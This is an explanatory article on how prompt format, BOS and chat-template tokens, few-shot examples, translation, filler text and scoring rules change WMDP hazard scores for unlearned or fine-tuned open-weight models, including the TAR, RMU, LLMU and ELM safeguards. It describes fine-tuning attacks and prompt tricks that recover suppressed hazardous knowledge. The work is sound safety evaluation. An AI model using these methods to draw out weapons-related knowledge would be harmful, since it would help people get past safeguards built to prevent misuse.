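# How evaluation prompts, few-shot examples and decoding change hazard scores measured after tampering with open-weight models

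## How a hazard score is measured after tampering

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of such models often build in safeguards against uses like weapons development and cyberattacks, and researchers attack those safeguards to test how well they work. They usually report a hazard score, a number that represents the model's dangerous knowledge or its compliance with harmful requests. This is most often the percentage of correct answers on a question set. The score depends on the model and what the attacker did to it, but also on how the tester worded the prompt, how the model generated its reply and the rule used to score that reply. These testing choices can change whether a safeguard is judged effective.

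### Why the test comes after an attack

A company that serves a model over the internet can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that once the weights are public, users can switch off any external filter and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also tamper with the model, which means changing its weights or internal activations to weaken a safeguard. They mostly do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a comparatively small set of examples. A score for the released model therefore describes a version that an attacker has no reason to keep.

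Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Filtering the training data removes hazardous documents before the model can learn from them. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers have consistently undone refusal training and unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps (a step is one update of the weights), and the most that outside testers have confirmed such safeguards can withstand is several hundred steps. Some models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands, though even an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

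A worst-case estimate is the highest hazard score that a given class of attackers could obtain from the model, so it must specify those attackers. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced the TAR safeguard, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker with full access to the weights and a limited budget, for instance 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They limit the budget because an attacker who could afford a large share of the original training cost could simply train an unprotected model.

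Developers rarely publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. They also note that existing toolkits for tampering tests do not fully address how much results depend on elicitation, the way a tester draws answers out of the model.

### One question, from dataset to prompt

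An evaluation harness is the software, together with its settings, that builds prompts, runs the model and computes the score. A common one is the LM Evaluation Harness, which the research group EleutherAI maintains. Suppose a dataset contains a harmless question about bread, four possible answers and a note that the second is correct. The harness passes this row through a prompt template, the fixed text and special tokens placed around each test question, and might produce:

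```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about cooking.

What makes bread dough rise?
A. Salt
B. Carbon dioxide given off by yeast
C. Sunlight
D. Cold water
Answer:
```

The tester chooses every part of this prompt, and could drop the first line, write "Question:" before the question, or leave out the four options. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop the LM Evaluation Harness, warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that even whitespace can shift a score. The harness's *Task Configuration Reference* gives a single space as the default separator between the prompt and the answer, so a test that follows the default checks for a space followed by "B" rather than "B" alone. Models read and write in tokens (words or fragments of words), and many models use different tokens for the two.

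A prompt can also include tokens that its reader never sees. The BOS token marks the beginning of a text. Some models were trained with it at the start of every text and behave oddly without it, and whether it appears in a test depends on the harness. In May 2024 a developer at EleutherAI proposed a change to force the BOS token for Google's Gemma models when the harness ran them through one particular piece of software. A chat template is a prompt template with role markers, which show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Chat models learned their conversational behavior from text in that form. The bread prompt above has no role markers, so it doesn't match the format that chat models were trained on.

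The tester may also put solved examples before the question, such as three other cooking questions, each with its correct letter. This is called few-shot prompting. Zero-shot prompting, the harness default, uses no solved examples. Examples show the model the expected form of answer, which can matter a good deal if fine-tuning has just disrupted how the model usually answers. The choice of examples matters too, and the harness draws them at random unless the tester fixes them.

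A tester can also let the model write out its reasoning before its final answer, which is called chain of thought. For example, the model might write that yeast feeds on sugar and gives off gas, which the dough traps, so the answer is B. The prompt has to leave room for this reasoning, and the tester then has to separate it from the answer. The release notes for EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) list an option, added in July 2025, that strips reasoning traces from model replies.

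When the model writes text, the tester must also choose how it picks each token. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same reply. Otherwise it samples, and a setting called the temperature controls how far the sampling departs from the most probable tokens. The recorded temperature may not be the one used. The same 2024 list of proposed changes at EleutherAI includes a fix for a bug in which one way of running models ignored the temperature the user had set.

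### Three rules for marking the answer

The model first outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which the harness can turn into a mark in several ways. The table gives invented numbers for the bread question. Log-probabilities are negative, and the one closest to zero represents the highest probability.

| Answer | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the full text | Tokens | Log-probability per token |
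|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Salt | 0.20 | −3.0 | 1 | −3.0 |
| B. Carbon dioxide given off by yeast | 0.31 | −5.4 | 6 | −0.9 |
| C. Sunlight | 0.04 | −5.0 | 1 | −5.0 |
| D. Cold water | 0.05 | −6.0 | 2 | −3.0 |

Letter-probability scoring counts whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Here that is B, which is correct, so the model gets the mark. The four letters have a combined probability of only 0.60, and the other 0.40 does not affect the score. Because the method always returns a letter, it cannot show whether the model would have refused or written nonsense when generating text freely.

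Full-answer-probability scoring compares the probabilities that the model gives to the complete answer texts. The harness feeds in each answer token by token and adds up the log-probabilities. Each extra token lowers the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. In the table's example, salt has the highest raw total, but dividing each total by the answer's length puts B first again. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, uses length-normalised scores to correct for this disadvantage, while *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of Arabic and Islamic culture, avoids it by scoring only the answer letters. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) calls full-answer scoring "hybrid" if the prompt lists the options and "cloze" if it does not.

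Generated-answer scoring lets the model write a reply and extracts its answer from the text. Suppose the most likely first token after the prompt is "The", with probability 0.35, rather than A or B. Greedy decoding then produces something like "The yeast gives off gas", which is correct but doesn't include an answer letter. If the extraction rule looks for a letter, it can't extract an answer from the reply. This is called a parse failure, and a harness will normally mark it wrong. The same model, with the same knowledge, therefore passes under the first rule, fails or passes under the second depending on whether a division is applied, and fails under the third.

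Parse failures can also push a score below chance. Random guessing on four-option questions should score 25%, but a model that guesses and gives no readable answer 40% of the time would score 15%, and a score that low reflects formatting more than ignorance.

Which scoring rule suits a model depends on its training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that probability scoring is more common for models that have only had pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text, because they have not yet learned to answer questions in a set form. Generated answers are standard for models with later training. The book adds that an evaluation works best when a model's ability to format answers does not limit its score. Tampering makes the choice harder, because an attack may leave a chat model somewhere between the two conditions.

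The effect also appears in models that nobody had safeguarded or attacked. Biderman and colleagues ran several pretrained models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 57 subjects, with the options listed in the prompt. Mistral-7B got 48.3% when the harness scored the full answers and 58.6% when it scored the letters, each with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Falcon-7B's score fell from 29.1% to 25.4%. Its letter score alone would suggest that it knew almost nothing, since guessing among the four options gives 25%. No single rule gave the higher score for every model, so using one fixed format may not give each model's maximum score.

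### WMDP, the usual question set

Most of the hazard scores in this field come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built for testing unlearning. It holds 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Chance is 25%. (The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a page on the first release, counts 4,157 questions, which is why totals differ between papers. Some later work also uses subsets cleaned of questions that a model can answer by shortcuts.)

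The standard format uses a zero-shot prompt without role markers, like the bread example, and letter-probability scoring. Li and colleagues specified a version of the LM Evaluation Harness because they knew that models are sensitive to prompting. Two papers that report WMDP accuracy can still have run rather different tests, because not every implementation uses this format. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a public implementation for a different harness, asks the same 3,668 questions but tells the model to reply with "ANSWER:" plus a letter, then extracts the letter from the written reply.

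WMDP is a proxy benchmark because publishing questions about how to build a weapon would itself be dangerous. Its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it. Specialists wrote the questions, at least two experts checked each one, and the team removed anything that the reviewers flagged as sensitive. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

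A low hazard score before tampering may not last. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text. In the paper's main results, all measured before any attack, RMU lowered the chat model Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, while MMLU fell by only one point. RMU was meant for closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot change. The paper also tested the open-weight case by applying RMU to Mistral-7B and then fine-tuning the model on the cybersecurity texts used for the unlearning. RMU did not stop the score from recovering. The experiment does not show whether the knowledge had stayed in the model or the fine-tuning taught it afresh, though the difference hardly matters to an attacker.

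Hazardous knowledge and compliance with harmful requests are measured with different tests, and a score on one is poor evidence about the other. Tamirisa and colleagues use WMDP to measure knowledge and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to measure refusal. For HarmBench they report the attack success rate, the share of requests on which the model produces the harmful output. A model with intact refusal training may decline every HarmBench request and still do well on WMDP, where letter-probability scoring gives it no chance to decline. A model that never learned any virology will comply with virology requests once its refusals are removed, but its answers will be of little use.

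### Recovery

A raw score after an attack means little without knowing what the model would have scored with no safeguard. Recovery is the part of the undefended model's above-chance score that the safeguarded model shows, usually after an attack:

recovery = (attacked score − chance) ÷ (undefended score − chance)

Zero means the attacked model scores no better than guessing, and one means the safeguard made no difference to the score. Values above one are possible because fine-tuning can add knowledge that the undefended model lacked.

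In the biology results of Tamirisa and colleagues, the undefended model scored 70.5%. Max Entropy, a safeguard they used for comparison, lowered the score to 33.2% before any attack, but the score averaged 60.1% across a collection of fine-tuning attacks. After attack, the model had therefore recovered (60.1 − 25) ÷ (70.5 − 25), or 77%, of the undefended model's score above the 25% expected from guessing. The same calculation before attack gives 18%. A real attacker would keep the best result rather than the average, so the worst-case score must be at least 60.1%.

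The attacked and undefended models have to be scored under the same settings. In the earlier MMLU results, the same untouched Mistral-7B scored 48.3 when measured by full answers and 58.6 when measured by letters. If the first were treated as the "attacked" score and the second as the "undefended" score, recovery would be (48.3 − 25) ÷ (58.6 − 25), or 69%, and the model would seem to have lost nearly a third of its knowledge. Matching the settings removes this error, but an attack can also leave a model worse at one format than the undefended version is, in which case a low recovery partly reflects lost formatting skill.

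### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark is a finite sample of possible questions, so an accuracy score carries sampling error. For accuracy *p* on *n* questions the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the three parts of WMDP, in percentage points:

| Questions | Number | Standard error at 25% accuracy | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
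| Chemistry | 408 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a biology score of 27% is consistent with guessing. A gap of a point or two between settings may be noise, but a gap of ten points is not.

Converting an attacked score to recovery magnifies its error, because the calculation divides by the gap between the undefended score and chance. For the biology model above, that gap is 45.5 points, so a standard error of 1.4 points in the attacked score becomes about 3 points of recovery. Undefended Zephyr-7B scored only 19 points above chance on cybersecurity, so an error of 1.1 points becomes nearly 6. Neither result includes the error in the undefended score.

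A comparison of two prompt formats on the same model can be more precise than the table suggests, because both runs use the same questions and only the questions whose marks change affect the difference in score. Suppose a new template turns 60 wrong biology answers right and 40 right ones wrong. The score rises by 1.6 points with a standard error of about 0.8, whereas two independent sets of questions would have given a standard error of 2.0. Few papers publish the question-by-question results needed for this calculation. The formula also leaves out variation from the attack itself. Fine-tuning the same safeguarded model twice, with the examples in a different order each time, may well produce two models whose scores differ by more than the sampling error on either score.

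## The TAR checkpoints: chat template, BOS token and answer extraction

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is a safeguard designed to survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and published the resulting weights. Researchers at Princeton University and Google then repeated their tests and also put the same questions to the model in a slightly different format. They found that adding one token to the start of the prompt raised the first published version's biology score by 16 points, before anyone had attacked the model.

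### How TAR works and how its authors tested it

TAR training has two stages. The first, an unlearning method called Random Mapping, assigns a fixed random direction to each token of hazardous text and trains the model until its internal activations on that text point in those directions. The model also trains on other text, called the retain set, to keep its other abilities. Random Mapping alone lowered the WMDP biology score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 59.4% on average.

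The second stage simulates such attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tune the model on hazardous biology text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and at several points measure the entropy of its predictions on other hazardous text. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty and is highest when it assigns equal probability to every possible next token. They then return to the weights from before the simulated attack and adjust them so that a similar attack should leave the entropy higher. (An exact adjustment would require tracing the effect of every weight through all 64 steps, so they approximate it with the gradient at the attacked weights.) Each adjustment also penalizes the model for performing worse on the retain set or for changing its internal activations on it. They repeat this cycle 750 times.

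They tested the biology version with 28 fine-tuning attacks. Two lasted 5,000 steps and the rest 1,000. The attacks differed in training text, learning rate, batch size and optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates). The model scored 24.0% before the attacks and 31.3% on average after them, a recovery of 14%. It also lost some general ability, scoring 54.9% on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the safeguard, compared with 67.3% for the undefended model.

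Two of the attacks broke the safeguard. Both used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. These two results barely moved the average, which covered 28 attacks. Twenty of the 28 also used the same hazardous text, which had appeared in the rehearsals.

The test covered a fair number of attacks, though many were similar, and it used only WMDP's standard zero-shot prompt with letter-probability scoring.

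### The same questions in four prompt formats

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two published versions of the biology model, which they call TAR-Bio-v1 and TAR-Bio-v2, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (first released in December 2024). They ran the standard prompt with and without the chat template, and each of those versions with and without the BOS token. The chat template puts the whole standard prompt inside a user turn and then adds a marker that opens the model's turn. The scores below are percentages on the WMDP biology questions, measured by letter probability on models that had not been attacked.

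| Format | Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No template, no BOS | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Template, no BOS | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| BOS, no template | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Template and BOS | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

The first row is the standard format, and its scores for the undefended model and v1 agree well with the original paper.

In that format, v1 appears to know nothing about the subject. Adding the BOS token raises its score by 15.8 points, and the standard error on each score is below 1.4 points. Adding the chat template instead raises it by 6 points. With both, v1 scores 35.4%, which is lower than with the BOS token alone and below the roughly 46% it would score if the two effects added up.

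Qi and colleagues conclude that v1 had not fully unlearned the material, which seems right. A BOS token carries no information about virology, so any knowledge behind the extra correct answers must already have been in the weights. Qi and colleagues do not explain why the token matters so much. Perhaps the hazardous text in TAR training mostly lacked it, which would make the safeguard depend on the token's absence, but this is a guess.

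Llama-3's official chat template already begins with a BOS token, so the "template, no BOS" row presumably used the official template with that token removed. An ordinary user of the model would rarely produce that prompt.

### Why the undefended model loses points

The chat template has the opposite effect on the undefended model. With the BOS token already present, adding the template lowers its score from 73.2% to 50.2%. Nobody had removed any knowledge from this model, so the 23-point drop must come from the way the test extracts its answers.

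Letter-probability scoring uses only the first token of the reply. The standard prompt ends with "Answer:", which in ordinary text would naturally be followed by a letter. With the chat template, the user's turn ends after "Answer:", and a chat model often begins its own turn with a sentence. Qi and colleagues observed this in v1, whose replies under the template were mostly free-form text that did not necessarily start with a letter. They do not report the same check for the undefended model, but v1 started out as that model, so the explanation very likely applies to it too.

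Suppose the correct option is C and the model, writing freely, would produce "The correct answer is C". Its first token would be "The", with a probability of perhaps 0.95. The four letters share the remaining 0.05 with every other possible first token. If A gets 0.004 and C gets 0.003, the harness records A and marks the answer wrong. A also has an advantage unrelated to the question, because it is an English word that can begin a sentence.

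The space before the letter could add to the loss. A reply at the start of a new turn has no such space, so a scoring program that looks for the spaced letter in both formats would compare four unlikely tokens when the chat template is used. Qi and colleagues do not specify which tokens they compared, so it is unclear whether this happened.

A chat template may therefore raise v1's score by weakening the safeguard, but it also lowers the score by moving the answer away from the position that the harness reads. These two effects would explain why the template raises the score when the BOS token is absent and lowers it when the token is present, though the table shows only the net result.

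### Recovery in each format

Recovery shows how much of the original ability each format brings out in v1. The raw scores do not, because the undefended model's score also changes with the format. Nobody had attacked v1 yet, so recovery here measures what the safeguard failed to suppress.

| Format | Undefended score above chance | v1 score above chance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No template, no BOS | 46.1 | −1.0 | −2% |
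| Template, no BOS | 31.5 | 5.0 | 16% |
| BOS, no template | 48.2 | 14.8 | 31% |
| Template and BOS | 25.2 | 10.4 | 41% |

v1 gets its highest raw score, 39.8%, with the BOS token alone, but its highest recovery comes from using the template as well. Adding the template costs v1 only 4.4 points and costs the undefended model 23, so v1 ends up with a larger share of a smaller total.

The raw score seems the better guide for a worst-case estimate. Someone who wants correct answers out of v1 will use the format that gives the most of them, and won't care that another format lowers the undefended model's score. The 41% recovery is also less certain than the 31%. If the two scores behind each recovery are independent, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for the 41% and about 3 for the 31%, so the gap between them could be chance.

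Scoring the two models in different formats would distort recovery here too. Recovery is 59% when v1's best result is measured against the undefended model's worst, and −4% when v1's worst result is used instead.

### Reading the whole reply

Since v1 tended to answer in sentences under the chat template, Qi and colleagues also scored its full replies. They prompted it with both the template and the BOS token, then had GPT-4o and human readers separately identify which option each reply gave. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds, and v1 consistently scored above 45% by either method. They counted replies with no usable answer as wrong, so parse failures could only have lowered the score.

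This is the comparison that Qi and colleagues put in the main part of their paper: about 25% in the standard format against more than 45% in the new one. It changes the template, the BOS token and the scoring rule all at once. The letter-probability results make it possible to separate them:

- In the standard format, v1 scores 24.0%.
- With the template and the BOS token, still by letter probability, it scores 35.4%.
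- With the same prompt, but with the answer taken from the full reply, it scores above 45%.

The new prompt therefore accounts for about 11 points of the rise, and reading the whole reply accounts for at least another 10. A tester who added the chat template but kept letter-probability scoring would have found only about half of the effect. Written answers with the BOS token and no chat template may be the best combination, but no result was reported for it. v1 got its highest letter score with the token and no template, and the written-answer tests without the template also left out the token.

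GPT-4o might have read a vague reply as the right option, because its instructions included the question and it probably knows many of the answers itself. It was told to choose E, meaning none of the four options, if the reply did not contain "the correct answer". Human readers provide a useful check, and they too put v1 above 45%. They read only the replies that lacked the phrase "The correct answer is", because a simple text search could handle the others.

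It is hard to say how much recovery this represents, because Qi and colleagues give no such score for the undefended model. If that score were 73.2%, the model's best result under letter scoring, v1's 45% would be a recovery of 41%. If it were 50.2%, the model's result on the templated letter test, the recovery would be 79%. The 79% is almost certainly too high, because the 50.2% is affected by the problem that reading full replies is meant to fix.

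### The contaminated data and the second version

On 14 October 2024, after Qi and colleagues had finished testing v1, Tamirisa and colleagues reported contamination in the instruction-following part of the retain set. They corrected the data, trained v2 and asked people to use that model instead. According to Qi and colleagues, a large number of biology items had got into the retain set. The part of each TAR update that was meant to make hazardous biology text unpredictable had therefore conflicted with the part that protected biology knowledge in the retain data.

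The contamination partly explains v1's results. Instruction-following data consists of requests and replies, so the protected knowledge would be easier to reach with a prompt in that form. But the largest rise under letter scoring came from the BOS token without a chat template, which the contamination doesn't explain.

The correction removed the jump. Scores for v2 range from 24.3% to 28.1% across the four formats, and the highest, in the standard format, is a recovery of only 7%. Qi and colleagues also had GPT-4o and human readers extract v2's answers from full replies, and again found no jump.

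v2 had a new problem, however, which was that it often wrote nonsense about ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues put together 100 harmless questions and measured how fluent the answers were. Asked "What is microbiology?", v2 returned a string of code fragments and unrelated words in several languages. Their measure of fluency was perplexity, which represents how unpredictable a text is to another language model, in this case the older GPT-2. Higher values usually mean less fluent text.

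| Model | No template, no BOS | Template, no BOS | BOS, no template | Template and BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.8 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| TAR-Bio-v1 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| TAR-Bio-v2 | 16.4 | 45.0 | 91.6 | 59.0 |

Perplexity is a crude measure, since repetitive text can also be very predictable, so v1's perplexity of 2.4 may not mean that it wrote better than the undefended model. But v2's perplexity was so much higher than the others' in every format that its answers must often have been garbled. The BOS token alone raised it from 16.4 to 91.6.

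The token had a similar effect on tests unrelated to biology. The next table gives accuracy in percent, again before any attack. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) of difficult reasoning tasks, and HumanEval of programming problems.

| Test | Undefended, with BOS | Undefended, no BOS | v2, with BOS | v2, no BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.9 | 74.4 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
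| BBH | 56.1 | 54.9 | 0.2 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | 54.5 | 54.7 | 0.0 | 21.1 |
| MMLU | 64.7 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 55.0 |

v2 solves about a fifth of the programming problems without the BOS token and none with it. The undefended model's scores on BBH and HumanEval hardly change. MMLU is the only test in the table that uses letter probabilities, and it shows almost none of this effect. On MMLU, v2 scores about 10 points below the undefended model with or without the BOS token. A model can evidently rank four letters reasonably well even when it cannot write a usable paragraph.

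This also makes v2's low hazard scores harder to interpret. The model may have lost the hazardous knowledge, or TAR training may have left it producing noise whenever a prompt looks like biology. In the second case, the model would be of little use to an attacker as released, but the knowledge might come back once fine-tuning stopped the noise.

Because the BOS token changed the results so much, Qi and colleagues ran the tests for their main comparison of TAR with the undefended model both with and without it. They reported the better result for the model on each test, meaning the higher score on tests of ability and the lower score on SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, which measure compliance with harmful requests. The main table's row for the v2 checkpoint therefore mixes prompt formats. It gives 32.2% compliance on SORRY-Bench, measured with the token (39.2% without), and 18.8% on HEx-PHI, measured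 without the token (21.8% with).

Their choice of format makes sense for critics of a safeguard, because they can't be accused of picking the one that made TAR look worst. Even in that format, v2 complied more often than the undefended model, whose compliance rates were 22.2% on SORRY-Bench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI. But a worst-case estimate should use the format with the highest compliance, because an attacker can easily add or remove a BOS token. The relevant figures for v2 before tampering are therefore at least 39.2% on SORRY-Bench and 21.8% on HEx-PHI.

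### Scores after an attack

Qi and colleagues attacked v2 by repeating three of the original fine-tuning attacks five times each, with the training text in a different random order each time. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%. The undefended model scored 71.1%, so this is a recovery of at least 76%.

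All of these post-attack scores were measured by letter probability in the standard format, with no chat template or BOS token. The attacked models were not tested in the other formats, which had greatly changed v1's scores. This may not matter much for the successful attacks, whose scores are already within about 11 points of the undefended model's, but it matters more for the runs that seemed to fail.

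A low score after an attack can have at least two causes. The first is that the attack damaged the model. The first few steps of fine-tuning on v2 produced extremely large gradients, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates caused such damage. A model damaged this way should score near chance whatever the prompt. The second is that the attack may have restored some knowledge that the model shows only in another format, as v1 did. Testing several formats could reveal this second case, and would be a fairer basis for saying that the safeguard had held.

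Even a score near chance in every format would not prove that the knowledge was gone. v2 scored near chance in all four formats before any attack, but its WMDP biology score largely recovered when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it only on the biology part of the retain set, which represents knowledge that TAR is supposed to preserve. They argue that this text could not have taught the model the missing material, so the model must still have contained it. The argument is good but may not be conclusive. Tamirisa and colleagues built that part of the retain set by taking biology-related text and removing whatever a language model labelled as cellular biology, and some of the remaining 42,426 samples may well have been relevant to the questions.

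No later published work appears to test attacked TAR models in the same four formats or examine their full replies. The missing letter scores would take little compute to get. For one attacked model, the four formats total 5,092 prompts, while a single attack of 1,000 steps with a batch size of 64 processes 64,000 training examples.

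## Few-shot examples and reworded questions on unlearned models

Besides adding a BOS token or a chat template, testers have put solved examples before the question, reworded it, translated it and padded it with irrelevant text to find out whether an unlearned model still has the knowledge that unlearning should have removed. Some of these prompts raised the hazard score more than tenfold, but the starting scores were far below chance, and much of the increase came from models giving a readable answer more often. Nearly all of these tests used models that nobody had attacked since the unlearning.

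### Tenfold increases from below chance

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LLMU trains the model to predict hazardous text badly while keeping its predictions on other text close to the original model's. They applied both methods to the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material and, in a separate experiment, to biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles.

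Their zero-shot prompt was the standard WMDP prompt with the subject name removed, because naming the subject made the models more likely to refuse. For the few-shot tests, they put five solved MMLU questions before each test question, all from a single subject such as physics, marketing or law, and they tried 17 subjects. They also tried 25 rewordings. These included translating the question and its options into one of eleven languages, turning the question into a poem or a conversation, replacing its technical terms, and adding filler text in English, Latin or Hindi. For each model, they reported the prompt that scored highest.

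The largest increases came from Llama with LLMU. Translating the biology questions into Hindi raised its score from 3.0% to 37.4%, and translating the cybersecurity questions into Farsi raised it from 1.0% to 17.8%. The paper's abstract attributes increases of more than tenfold to five-shot prompts or simple rewording, but these two increases came from translation. The largest WMDP increase that the paper credits to five-shot prompting was from 10.6% to 24.1%.

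Letter-probability scoring could hardly give a score as far below chance as 1%, so these scores must be based on what the models wrote, with unanswered questions marked wrong. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on answered questions alone, so we can calculate how often each model answered. Llama with LLMU answered about 5% of the biology questions in English and 77% in Hindi. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% in English to 49% in Hindi, so the score rose because the model answered far more often. On cybersecurity, the final score of 17.8% is still worse than guessing.

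The low starting scores were partly a result of how the models were chosen. Doshi and Stickland went through saved versions of each model until they found one that scored under 20% on the benchmark and still did reasonably well on general tests. That cutoff is below chance, so this rule favors versions that often fail to answer. (Zephyr with RMU is an exception on WMDP, because they used the version that the inventors of RMU had published. It started at 14.6% on biology, so it had the same problem.)

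### How to count a reply with no answer

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar set of prompts on eight unlearning methods and three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). The researchers scored the WMDP biology questions both by written output and by the probabilities of the answer letters. For written output, the model's next token had to be exactly A, B, C or D, and they counted anything else as a parse failure.

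Zephyr with RMU answered about 40% of the questions in the right format, and about 40% of those answers were correct. Its score depends on how the tester handles the other 60% of the questions. The recovery in the last column is calculated using the undefended model's score of 66.5%.

| Treatment of parse failures | Calculation | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 0.4 × 0.4 | 16% | −22% |
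| Give them the chance score | 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 | 31% | 14% |
| Drop them | 0.4 | 40% | 36% |

The exact figures are 36.9% in the right format and 38.7% of those correct, which give 14.3%, 30.1% and 38.7%.

Letter-probability scoring helps to choose between the three because it produces an answer for every question. The model scored 30.2% with this method, almost the same as under the chance treatment. The most probable letter was correct on 38.9% of the questions where a letter was the most probable next token, and on 25.2% of the rest, which is chance level. Dropping the failures therefore overstates the model's knowledge, because the questions it answered were not a random sample. They may have been the ones on which RMU disrupted the model's activations least, though nobody seems to have checked.

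This agreement depends on the model. Scoring only one token would have missed the answers that the first TAR checkpoint wrote as sentences. Unlearned models can also produce gibberish, in which case reading more of the output doesn't help.

Jang and colleagues found that the written-output and letter scores matched closely, and concluded that the models were not hiding knowledge by avoiding the answer format. But in the main comparison they scored parse failures at 25%, the chance level. With failures marked wrong, the same RMU model scores 14.3% by written output and 30.2% by letters. Their conclusion still seems right for RMU, because the letter score on the failed questions was at chance.

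Scoring unanswered questions at chance changes the earlier results substantially. In the table below, each arrow goes from the score with the ordinary zero-shot prompt to the score with the best prompt that Doshi and Stickland found. All scores are percentages, and the models had not been attacked.

| Model and questions | Best prompt | Share answered | Score, unanswered marked wrong | Score, unanswered at chance |
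|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama LLMU, biology | Hindi translation | 5 → 77 | 3.0 → 37.4 | 26.7 → 43.2 |
| Llama LLMU, cybersecurity | Farsi translation | 2 → 38 | 1.0 → 17.8 | 25.5 → 33.3 |
| Zephyr LLMU, biology | Bengali translation | 27 → 76 | 18.5 → 25.4 | 36.8 → 31.3 |
| Zephyr RMU, biology | Hindi translation | 37 → 91 | 14.6 → 29.3 | 30.3 → 31.5 |
| Zephyr RMU, cybersecurity | Five law questions | 27 → 65 | 10.6 → 24.1 | 28.9 → 32.9 |
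| Llama RMU, biology | Five mathematics questions | 36 → 70 | 10.8 → 21.3 | 26.7 → 28.8 |
| Llama RMU, cybersecurity | Technical terms removed | 18 → 60 | 6.0 → 16.4 | 26.5 → 26.4 |

Llama with LLMU did show more knowledge when questioned in Bengali. Its extra answers were right much more often than guesses would be, and its recovery on biology rose from 4% to 40%. That is a serious failure of unlearning, though it looks very different from a twelvefold increase. Recovery in the RMU models changed by four points at most. It fell for Zephyr with LLMU, because the model answered few questions in English but got a high share of those right, and its Bengali answers were less accurate.

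These corrected scores have two weaknesses. The best prompt in each row was chosen by counting unanswered questions as wrong, and a different prompt might score highest after the correction. There are also no letter-probability scores for LLMU, so scoring its unanswered questions at chance may miss knowledge that remains in the model. If so, the starting scores for LLMU are too low and the increases too large.

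### Irrelevant Hindi text and the ELM models

Jang and colleagues tested a version of Zephyr unlearned with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). It scored 30.2% by letter probability on the original questions. When they put a passage of Hindi filler text before each question, it scored 57.3% by written output and 57.1% by letter probability, against 66.5% for the undefended model. This 78% recovery required no change to the weights and had nothing to do with parse failures.

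The passage is placeholder text that states it contains no real information, so it cannot have taught the model any biology. It also raised the scores of other ELM models, measured by letter probability. One based on Mistral-7B rose from 28.9% to 47.2%, and one based on the pretrained Llama-3-8B rose from 34.5% to 59.2%.

It is unclear why the Hindi filler works. Translating the questions into Hindi left the Zephyr model at about 29%, so Hindi alone is not enough. English and Latin filler raised it to about 40%, so a long irrelevant opening explains at most part of the effect. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way Hindi text breaks into tokens may disrupt the suppression learned in ELM training, but they did not test this. They did train probes, which are small classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's internal activations. Probes on the ELM model predicted the answers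 much better with the Hindi filler in the prompt than without it. Probes on the RMU model revealed no useful information either way.

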